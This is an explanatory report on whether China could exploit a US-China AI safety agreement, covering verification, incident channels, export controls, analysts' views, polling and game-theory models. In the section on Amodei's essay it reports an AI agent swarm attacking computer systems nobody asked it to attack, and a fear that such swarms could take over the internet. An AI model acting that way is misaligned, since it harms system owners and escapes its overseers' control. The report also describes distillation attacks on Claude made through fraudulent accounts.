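# American fears that China would exploit an AI safety agreement

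## What an AI safety agreement could contain, and four ways it might be exploited

An AI safety agreement is any commitment between governments that aims to reduce danger from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some only require officials to exchange information, while the strictest would limit what either side may develop. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and major military operations, but they had not agreed to anything that would slow development. Many people in Washington fear that any further step, and perhaps the steps already taken, would let China exploit American good faith, using an agreement or the talks to gain an advantage over the United States.

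### The two countries and the technology

The United States and China matter more than other states here because they produce almost all frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train and run models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of data and reports from the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. Dror Poleg, who charted the models in Epoch's database by country, found that the two together account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. A rule that bound both countries would reach nearly every frontier developer, but if it bound only one, the other could still build whatever the rule restricted.

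The American lead is the time China would need to match current American models, usually given in months. Washington tries to protect it with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls can target a chokepoint because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In November 2026 the best chip a Chinese buyer could get under license was the H200, a second-tier product of the American chip designer Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the Commerce Department also moved against a workaround, renting computing power in data centers outside China.

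Chinese developers can also copy an American model's abilities without importing chips. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and the dispute is about distilling somebody else's. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Two months later a White House memo made a similar charge against foreign entities "principally based in China", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026).

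Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody needs to copy them secretly. Chinese companies are pushing for wide adoption of cheap, open models, while most American frontier models stay closed, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). No government can recall a model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it, so an agreement's rules for open-weight models have to take effect before release.

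### Five kinds of agreement

Agreements differ in how much they constrain the parties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty on AI far beyond human ability, has governments begin by monitoring and sharing information, then make voluntary commitments, then accept verified limits, and finally reach a formal agreement. Verification is checking, by technical or other means, that a party does what it promised. As the commitments become stricter, the need for verification grows, and what would count as exploitation also changes.

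Exchanging information is the least demanding kind of agreement. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold official talks of this kind. The Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the talks are for exchanging views "on risks and benefits related to AI". Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after President Trump's name for the technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China could exploit such talks without breaking any promise, by learning more than it shares. For example, American officials might describe how a company's safeguards failed under testing, and hear in return a summary of regulations that Beijing had already published. The imbalance can also favor the United States. *Renewed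 US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports the view of former officials that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

A duty to warn of incidents goes a little further, because it requires a government to speak when it might prefer to stay silent. The incident channel is the agreed line through which each government would warn the other of serious AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the proposal as covering incidents that threaten national security. A party could exploit the channel by receiving warnings and never sending any. It could also use a warning to mount attacks. If Washington reported that a model had found a flaw in widely used software, Chinese defenders could patch their own systems while Chinese hackers tried the same flaw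 on American ones. Silence would currently be hard to call a breach, because the thresholds for an alert are unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement covers who would staff the channel or what happens after a warning. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the September summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

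Shared testing standards commit the parties to examine models in the same way, ideally before release. The clearest case so far is an agreement between allies. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, agreed to "build a common approach to AI safety testing" and planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Washington and Beijing have not gone that far, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

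The main problem with common tests between rivals is that they can leak sensitive information, and the risk depends heavily on what is being tested. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) singles out evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, which involve security information that could leak to the partner. To find out whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen, testers need to know which steps usually go wrong and how an expert would fix them. A Chinese partner could exploit the standard by passing that knowledge to a weapons program, even if China faithfully tested all its own models.

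Use bans forbid certain applications of AI without restricting its development. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) rated this the most significant advance the official talks had produced. In 2026 Trump and Xi reached a wider understanding on human involvement in military decisions. A party could exploit such a ban by continuing the forbidden use under a generous reading of the text, which is easier when the wording is loose. In a single sentence quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent described the 2026 understanding as covering "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". A drone swarm that chose its own targets in a border skirmish would violate the broader version but might well comply with the narrower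 one.

Limits on development are the most restrictive terms an agreement could contain. Governments might cap the compute used to train a model or temporarily halt the largest training runs. No such limit binds the United States and China. In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. The danger Americans raise about such limits is breakout, in which one party leaves the agreement, openly or secretly, and gains an advantage before the other can respond. For instance, China might continue training in an undeclared data center while American companies kept to the limits.

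A limit could also go wrong even if nobody trained AI in secret. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how governments would decide when to relax a limit, and warns that someone who wanted to keep it in force might cause AI incidents on purpose. The burden of checking could also fall mostly on one side, because monitors go where the chips are. In a scenario from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears a runaway American advance and threatens war. In the agreement that follows, China checks that American development is moving slowly.

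### The four fears

American objections to an agreement with China are based on four fears, which should be stated separately because any one of them could be right even if the others are wrong.

One fear is that the United States would slow down under an agreement while China slowed down less or not at all, allowing China to catch up sooner.

The fear of undetected cheating is that China would sign an agreement and then break it without the United States finding out in time to respond.

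One fear is that China would keep using AI for its military, surveillance and censorship, whatever safety agreement it had signed.

One fear is that China would use talks to gain technology. Chinese participants could take home knowledge from meetings, joint tests or shared data, or Beijing could demand looser export controls in exchange for signing.

Of these, only undetected cheating requires breaking the agreement. The United States could lose its lead even if both sides complied. For example, if the agreement capped models at the level of the best American one, American companies would have to stop at once, while Chinese companies could lawfully keep working until they caught up. Continued military and repressive use may also be lawful if the agreement does not mention it. Better verification would not address that fear. A wider agreement would help, but it would be harder to reach.

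How much technology the United States would give away in a meeting between officials depends on what the meeting adds to what Chinese developers already learn from published research and, if Anthropic's account is right, from large-scale distillation. A general discussion of risks may add almost nothing, but sharing the detailed contents of a bioweapons test could be serious. The other fears also depend on the kind of agreement. A channel for communicating about incidents hardly threatens the American lead, whereas a cap on training threatens it directly, and an exchange of views offers very little to cheat on.

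### What could settle a belief about China

Each fear rests on beliefs about what China has, does or would do. Some of these beliefs are testable, meaning that the person who holds one can name an observation that would weaken it. It then matters a good deal where that observation would have to come from.

Public data are enough to test some beliefs, such as the belief that Chinese buyers obtain large numbers of advanced chips despite the export controls. Epoch AI compared trade records and found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the figures had matched, the belief would have lost some of its support. But public data do not always give a precise answer. Epoch's broader estimate of the compute smuggled into China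 through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 equivalents. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Other beliefs can be tested only with Chinese cooperation. Outsiders can estimate how large a Chinese data center is. Epoch, for example, estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center. But unless spies got lucky, finding out whether such a site was training a model above an agreed limit would require inspectors or instruments at the site, or records from it, and China would have to allow this.

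Beliefs about a country's future intentions can be tested only after the fact. A skeptic may believe that China would respect a limit until it had caught up and then withdraw. No inspection today could confirm or refute that, and China's leaders may not know themselves what they would do. Past conduct is only limited evidence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* raises the same difficulty about safety, noting that a period without AI incidents under a limit is weak evidence for relaxing it, because it is far from clear that development would stay safe without the limit.

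A strategic prior is an assumption about a rival or about power that someone holds before seeing the evidence and uses to interpret it. One example is Trump's repeated declaration, quoted by ABC News, that the nation that leads on AI "wins". The declaration includes no account of what winning is or when it happens, so measuring the lead can show who is ahead but not that being ahead matters less than Trump thinks. The assumption isn't foolish for that reason, since a government facing a secretive rival has to assume something.

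It is often unclear from the wording of a belief whether it is a testable claim or a prior. Two officials may both say that China will cheat. One would reconsider after five years of clean inspections, so that official is making a testable claim. The other would take the clean inspections as a sign that China had hidden its work well, so no inspection regime, however intrusive, could make an agreement look safe to that official.

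## What American officials, analysts and the public say

Public statements about China are evidence of what the speakers believe, or want others to think they believe, but they are very weak evidence about China itself. They are still useful because some speakers name a condition under which they would accept an agreement, which makes at least part of their belief testable. Speakers who don't name a condition, such as a senator making a brief comment to a reporter, have not necessarily ruled out an agreement.

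### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, so progress could outrun anyone's ability to control it. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought that with even an extra year or two, researchers could greatly reduce the risk by learning to make models behave as intended.

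The essay proposed three steps, none of which would halt training. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

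Without the third step, the plan can go only as far as the American lead over China allows. Amodei argued that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026). If American companies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding. If nothing went wrong, they could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

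Amodei could ask for a slowdown and tight chip controls in the same essay because anything that lengthens the American lead gives American companies more time to spend on safety without falling behind. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also wanted action against unauthorized distillation and better security at the AI companies. He hoped for an extra year or two, but one prominent estimate from that spring put the lead at only eight months. On those figures, the plan needs either a longer lead or Chinese participation, and ABC News quotes Amodei as saying that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

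Amodei's main condition is verification. In late November, he welcomed the new incident channel with China but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A week later, according to Betz (2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*), he was willing to back a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China. The two statements are compatible if the first was about a pause without such a freeze. His verification condition is partly testable, since people could find out whether inspectors can get into Chinese data centers, but much depends on how much checking would satisfy him.

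Another part of the fear looks more like a prior belief about who should lead in AI. The November essay says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. An Anthropic paper on two scenarios for 2028 had taken the same position in May 2026. It said that democracies must lead in AI and credited export controls with helping to protect their advantage in compute. Better verification could show that China was keeping to a limit, but not that it would be a tolerable leader.

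In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that the essay asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A high score on a test of AI models does not produce a drone force, which also requires minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units. Bauschard would want to know which capability China led in, by how much, and whether the advantage would survive the next model release. For example, a Chinese system that could attack American infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect, counter or repair would be a serious advantage. This is a useful correction because it replaces general alarm with something analysts could look for.

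Bauschard's other objection is weaker. He says Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes in the passage on China that it will obey the state that owns it. But the passage covers both the risk that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems and the risk that they might keep control and use them to dominate others. Shultz's complaint is harder to answer. He says Amodei implied, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Shultz also reports that Amodei told CBS News the US and China could probably agree to ban using AI to make biological weapons, so Amodei's distrust depends on what an agreement would cover.

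Amodei's rivals quickly supported him. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, according to the timeline in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. These statements do not show that all three support the whole plan, since Musk's, for instance, did not mention chip controls or an agreement with Beijing.

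President Trump rejected an AI slowdown the next day. He told reporters that the United States was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He conceded that guardrails were possible, but said the people asking for them were "bringing up things that won't happen". On September 14 he called the warnings a hoax, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

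Trump was expressing two separate beliefs here, that falling behind China would be disastrous and that the dangers of AI are small. If China let inspectors into every large data center, that would weaken the case for racing, but it would not be evidence about how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to make concessions for even a perfectly verified agreement. In the remarks that Stanciuc and Garekar report, Trump did not say what evidence would change his mind about either belief.

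David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI czar, attacked the proposal on other grounds, which would be just as strong if China were entirely trustworthy. Garekar reports that Sacks thought it smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. Sacks wrote that any company frightened by its own models was free to slow down, and that the companies also had a selfish motive, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

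China's commerce ministry, Stan reports, called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

Trump's government went further than his remarks in Ireland suggested. Later that month it agreed with Beijing on official talks and an incident channel. Amodei wrote in his November essay that a White House accord on superintelligence also recommended steps similar to his outside evaluators. The talks and the channel do not limit development, so Trump had not reversed himself.

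### Analysts who distrust an agreement

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, led American policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council. During Trump's first term, he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. His paper *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, recommended a dialogue limited to safety, along with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

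McGuire accepts that the two countries share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, and that they will eventually have to cooperate. But he argues that Beijing currently worries more about falling further behind than about that danger. As long as Beijing thinks it can catch up, he says, it will refuse any limit that would prevent this and treat safety talks as a way to get technology. He cites China's arms control record and the official AI talks of 2024, where he says Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls.

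McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen its controls, let China catch up and hope it acts in good faith. It could wait for an AI disaster to have the effect that the Cuban Missile Crisis had on American and Soviet leaders, who signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing within a year. Or it could tighten the controls until China was so far behind that limits on American AI looked attractive. McGuire prefers tightening the controls and thinks the American lead could grow from eight months to 18 or 24.

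Unlike most of the other skeptics, McGuire says what would have to change before he would expect a serious agreement. But the United States could test his policy only by carrying it out. If the American lead reached two years and Beijing still refused every limit, McGuire might conclude that he had been wrong, or that the gap was still too small.

Other analysts expect a wider lead to have different effects. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. McGuire would also apply pressure, but he wants to widen the gap. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI. If that is right, maximum pressure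 could cause a crisis before it led to negotiations.

McGuire writes that any agreement reached under present conditions would be "impossible to verify", yet he expects that a China that was far behind would comply because it would fear detection by superior American models. If better AI can detect cheating, then verification is hard today because the tools aren't good enough, and it might become easier as they improve, even if the American lead stayed the same.

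McGuire argued that nuclear weapons were probably the only military area in which both governments would give up the advantages of AI. Later in 2026, Trump and Xi reached their broader understanding on human involvement in military decisions. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, because the wording is so loose that neither side may have given up anything it wanted.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about what talks could lead to. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, also written shortly before the May summit, supports regular dialogue, crisis lines and voluntary norms but opposes any binding limit. It says a treaty can fail because a party openly withdraws, as Japan did from the naval limits of the 1920s, or secretly cheats, as the Soviet Union did on biological weapons. In both cases, the country that complies has changed its plans to fit a limit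 that its rival ignores.

The R Street Institute argues that AI is a bad subject for a treaty because cheating would be easy to do and hard to detect. It says AI has no measure like the tonnage once counted for navies, because the number of parameters in a model is a poor guide to what it can do. R Street does not say what would change its mind, but its argument depends on this claim about verification, which researchers can investigate. Parameters are not the best example, since a limit on development could count compute instead. R Street would still have an argument if cheating were easy to detect, because a country could leave the treaty openly. To judge that risk, a government would need to know how quickly it could restart its own work.

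R Street also objected to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. It wanted engineers and scientists at the talks, and worried that finance officials would agree to formal commitments just to have something to announce. Changing the delegation would partly address this objection.

*Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), a Force Distance Times paper, makes the broadest case against cooperation. It calls China a bad-faith actor that exploits others' cooperation. Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, who wrote it, are senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington. Their leading example is Westinghouse, the American nuclear company, which agreed in 2006 to supply reactor technology to China. Over the following decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs, and by 2020 China had a state-owned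 competitor. They also cite China's conduct on sanctions against North Korea, the early spread of COVID-19 and coal.

From this record they predicted that Beijing would offer to cooperate on AI safety in exchange for looser technology controls. It would then sign agreements that held back American companies, break those agreements, and demand further concessions for complying in future. McGuire's account of the 2024 talks, if accurate, gives some support to the prediction about controls. But complaining about controls at a meeting is much less than obtaining concessions and then breaking a promise, and by December 2026 there was no limit on AI development for China to break.

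The article says that cooperation "should be earned, not assumed", which seems to leave China a way to earn it, but it does not explain how. One of its examples, the Westinghouse case, shows a risk in transferring valuable technology. That risk bears more on joint testing of sensitive models than on an emergency telephone line.

### Analysts who would try for one

Other writers share this distrust but favor a different policy. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, thinks Amodei's plan does not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that the United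 States was serious, and then negotiate.

Lifland is unusually specific about what would change this policy. If negotiations failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing to China. People would still argue about whether those conditions had been met, because a Chinese refusal might show determination to race or might mean that the American offer was bad.

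His disagreement with Amodei is more about how long it takes to make AI safe than about China's character. If it takes a year or two, a modest lead with strong export controls might provide much of that time. If it takes ten years, no plausible lead is long enough, and the choice is between an agreement and a large risk. So two people with the same view of Beijing could differ about whether to negotiate.

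The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommends that Washington use the official talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. It notes that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to build the capacity for international pacing. R Street treats poor verification as a reason to sign nothing, while the Institute for Progress wants work on verification to start now so that a later government has the option of signing. The two positions are compatible, because a government could decline to sign a limit this year and still fund the research it would need to decide whether to sign one later.

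### The parties in Congress

After the May summit, Semafor asked three senators about the planned talks, and their answers did not split along party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's approach and wanted to discuss parameters for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was not opposed but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a dialogue would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

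Views within each party are also mixed outside Congress. McGuire, who served under Biden, wants maximum pressure on China. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, wanted the September talks to look for ways for both countries to slow frontier AI development. Among Republicans, Trump opposed a slowdown but also opened the talks. Three senators are too few to measure opinion in Congress, but they show that neither party has a single view.

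None of the three told Semafor exactly what would change his mind. Kim came closest, saying his support would depend on the details. Blumenthal said he did not see a path "right now", which suggests his objection may not be permanent. His worry about theft is also fairly specific, so investigators could look for stolen material after a round of talks, or negotiators could keep technical secrets off the agenda. Lankford did not say what Chinese behavior would lead him to withdraw his support.

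### Holsti's study of John Foster Dulles

Political scientists have a method for testing whether a speaker's view of a rival responds to events. Ole Holsti used it in *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), a study of John Foster Dulles, American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti collected Dulles's statements about the Soviet Union from 434 public documents, including speeches, press conferences and testimony to Congress.

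Coders broke each statement into simple assertions. For example, "the hostile Soviet government is losing ground in Europe" contains one assertion that the government is hostile and another that it is failing. They scored each assertion's direction and strength on a scale from minus three to plus three. Holsti sorted the assertions under four headings: whether Soviet policy was friendly or hostile, whether the country was strong or weak, whether its policies were succeeding or failing, and whether it was good or bad in general. He could then track the four scores over time and see which moved together.

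Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile in some periods than in others, but when he did, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful. His general judgment of it stayed strongly negative and hardly changed with how hostile he thought it was. In 1956, for instance, when Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the cut to economic need rather than a wish for better relations, and suggested that the men might go to work making more dangerous weapons.

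Holsti called this pattern the "inherent bad faith" model. A person who holds it takes a rival's hostile acts as proof of what the rival is like and its conciliatory acts as signs of weakness or as tricks, so nothing the rival does can improve its reputation. If concessions come from weakness, the sensible response is more pressure, and a rival that wanted better relations would learn that concessions don't improve them.

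Holsti's study does not establish whether Dulles was wrong about the Soviet Union, which may really have made concessions because it was weak. Holsti measured how Dulles's statements varied but had no separate measure of Soviet motives to compare them with. Public statements also serve political purposes, although some of Dulles's associates told Holsti that the secretary's public and private views matched. Because the study covers only one man, it cannot show how common the pattern is among officials.

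A single article is not enough to show that the label fits any of today's skeptics, though there are some similarities. The 2024 article forecasts that Beijing will use "purported" cooperation to win concessions, so an offer of cooperation would fit its picture of China about as well as a refusal. McGuire, like Dulles, expects Beijing to make concessions when it is behind and afraid. Unlike Dulles, McGuire thinks that China would keep an agreement made under those conditions and that the United States should then want one.

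A proper study would need many statements by the same person, made before and after China did something conciliatory. A researcher could begin one in the autumn of 2026 by collecting what each skeptic said about China before the September agreement on talks and an incident channel, and what they said a year after it. If China used the channel promptly and a skeptic's view of China did not change at all, there would be reason to suspect the pattern. If the view improved a little, that would show the skeptic's claim had been testable.

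### What the public thinks

Polls measure a different kind of belief, since most respondents have never had to think about the terms of an agreement. In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a majority of American adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Of those polled, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

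About eight in ten adults in the poll also said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Both Republicans and Democrats were concerned about the speed of AI development, and 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

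Respondents rated each goal separately, so someone could call both human control and competition with China extremely important, and many probably did. People may think AI is moving too fast for reasons that have nothing to do with an agreement. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota who was mostly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. The 64% therefore does not establish support for slowing down while China continues, or even for slowing down together.

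Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 American adults in the spring of 2025. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose rules and slower development, while 9% chose speed. Because the question made people choose, this is strong evidence that Americans will accept some delay for safety. But the question did not mention China, and an opponent of an agreement would say that it left out the main drawback.

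Poll results on an AI agreement may depend heavily on how the question describes China. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. If that holds for AI, support for an agreement would be lower in a poll that described China as a dangerous rival than in one that described it as the other leading developer.

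Survey experiments can measure such effects by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. Michael Horowitz used this method to study autonomous weapons in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Americans became significantly more willing to develop the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups might do so. This suggests opinion on restraint depends partly on what rivals are doing, though building a weapon differs from signing an agreement.

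The same design would work well for studying fears about China. One group would read about an agreement to limit the largest AI models, a second about the same agreement with inspectors in both countries, and a third about one in which China had to slow down first. If support were much higher in the second group than in the first, public distrust would be largely about verification. If support were low in all three groups, better inspections would not be enough to win the public over.

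## What models of racing and cheating predict

Whether to sign an agreement with China depends on more than trust. An official who expects China to cheat might still sign if the United States would find out early enough to catch up, while one who expects China to comply might refuse because a single successful deception would be ruinous. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how much trust is enough to justify signing and which beliefs the decision depends on.

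### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose each country either restrains its AI development or races. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does best by racing while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
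|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | −10, 15 |
| United States races | 15, −10 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 15 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and −10 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 4 each, instead of the 10 each they would get by both holding back. An unenforced promise to hold back would not help, because each country would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

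The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while each could catch a hare alone. The only payoff that has to change is the one for racing while the other country holds back, which is now 6.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | −10, 6 |
| United States races | 6, −10 | 4, 4 |

Each country now prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In this case, fear alone can start a race, even if neither country wants to exploit the other.

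Which table fits AI depends mainly on what a country expects to gain by winning. The prisoner's dilemma fits if the winner would control a superhuman system and could use it to dominate everyone else. Winning alone is worth much less if the winner would probably lose control of the system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then rejects that case, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. It concludes that verification need not be perfect, because each side only needs enough confidence to prefer restraint.

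That conclusion holds only if both governments believe in the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how one game can turn into the other. It models two firms whose progress carries a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and suggests the model may also apply to the United States and China. When the risk is low compared with the gain from further progress, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. So two officials who agree about Beijing's character could make opposite predictions about its behavior because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or how dangerous Beijing thinks it is.

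### How much trust signing requires

Let q be the chance that China complies with an agreement. Let d be the chance that, if China cheats, the United States finds out in time to resume racing without loss. Mutual restraint is again worth 10 to the United States, a race 4, and undetected Chinese cheating −10. If the United States refuses to sign, both countries race. Signing is therefore better when

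10q + (1 − q)(4d − 10(1 − d)) > 4

With d = 0.5, an agreement that China breaks is worth −3 on average, because the United States has an even chance of getting 4 or −10. The condition becomes 10q − 3(1 − q) > 4, so q has to be above about 0.54. With d = 0.9, a broken agreement is worth 2.6, and q only has to be above about 0.19. In that case, an official who thought there was a 75% chance that China would cheat should still sign.

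The result also depends heavily on how bad it would be to miss the cheating. If missing it is worth −100, the United States needs q above about 0.63 even when d is 0.9.

| Lowest q at which signing pays | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected cheating worth −10 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Undetected cheating worth −100 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Of these inputs, d is the easiest to measure. A government could have one team hide a training run while another looked for it, and could time how long companies took to restart their work. These trials would give only a rough figure, because a real adversary might hide a run better than the test team did. China's record under other agreements is some evidence about q, but no past agreement closely resembles a limit on frontier AI, so any estimate of q will depend largely on the estimator's prior.

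The payoffs also partly reflect prior beliefs. Analysts can estimate how many months of lead the United States would lose, but whether they score that loss at −10 or −100 depends on what they think China would do with the advantage. Someone who expects the United States to win a race and thinks the dangers are imaginary might value the race at 12. Signing would then never be the better choice, however trustworthy China was, because the agreement is worth only 10. This is close to the position Trump expressed in September 2026.

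### How detection deters cheating

The calculation so far treats q as fixed, but China is more likely to comply if it expects the United States to catch it cheating. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, would build an agreement around this incentive in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable enough, and damaging enough to the cheater, that compliance is the rational choice.

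Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much detection that would take. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause. Each gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race, 3.2 from a secret breakout that its rival fails to answer, and 0.6 from waiting while its rival advances. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. But if monitors discover the breakout in time, the rival resumes racing and the cheater gets 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery removes the incentive to cheat, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

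This is encouraging for verification, but 68% of attempted breakouts would still succeed at that level of monitoring. The United States would rely on China to value the outcomes roughly as Gan does. If a successful breakout were worth 10 to China instead of 3.2, the chance of discovery needed would rise to about 83%.

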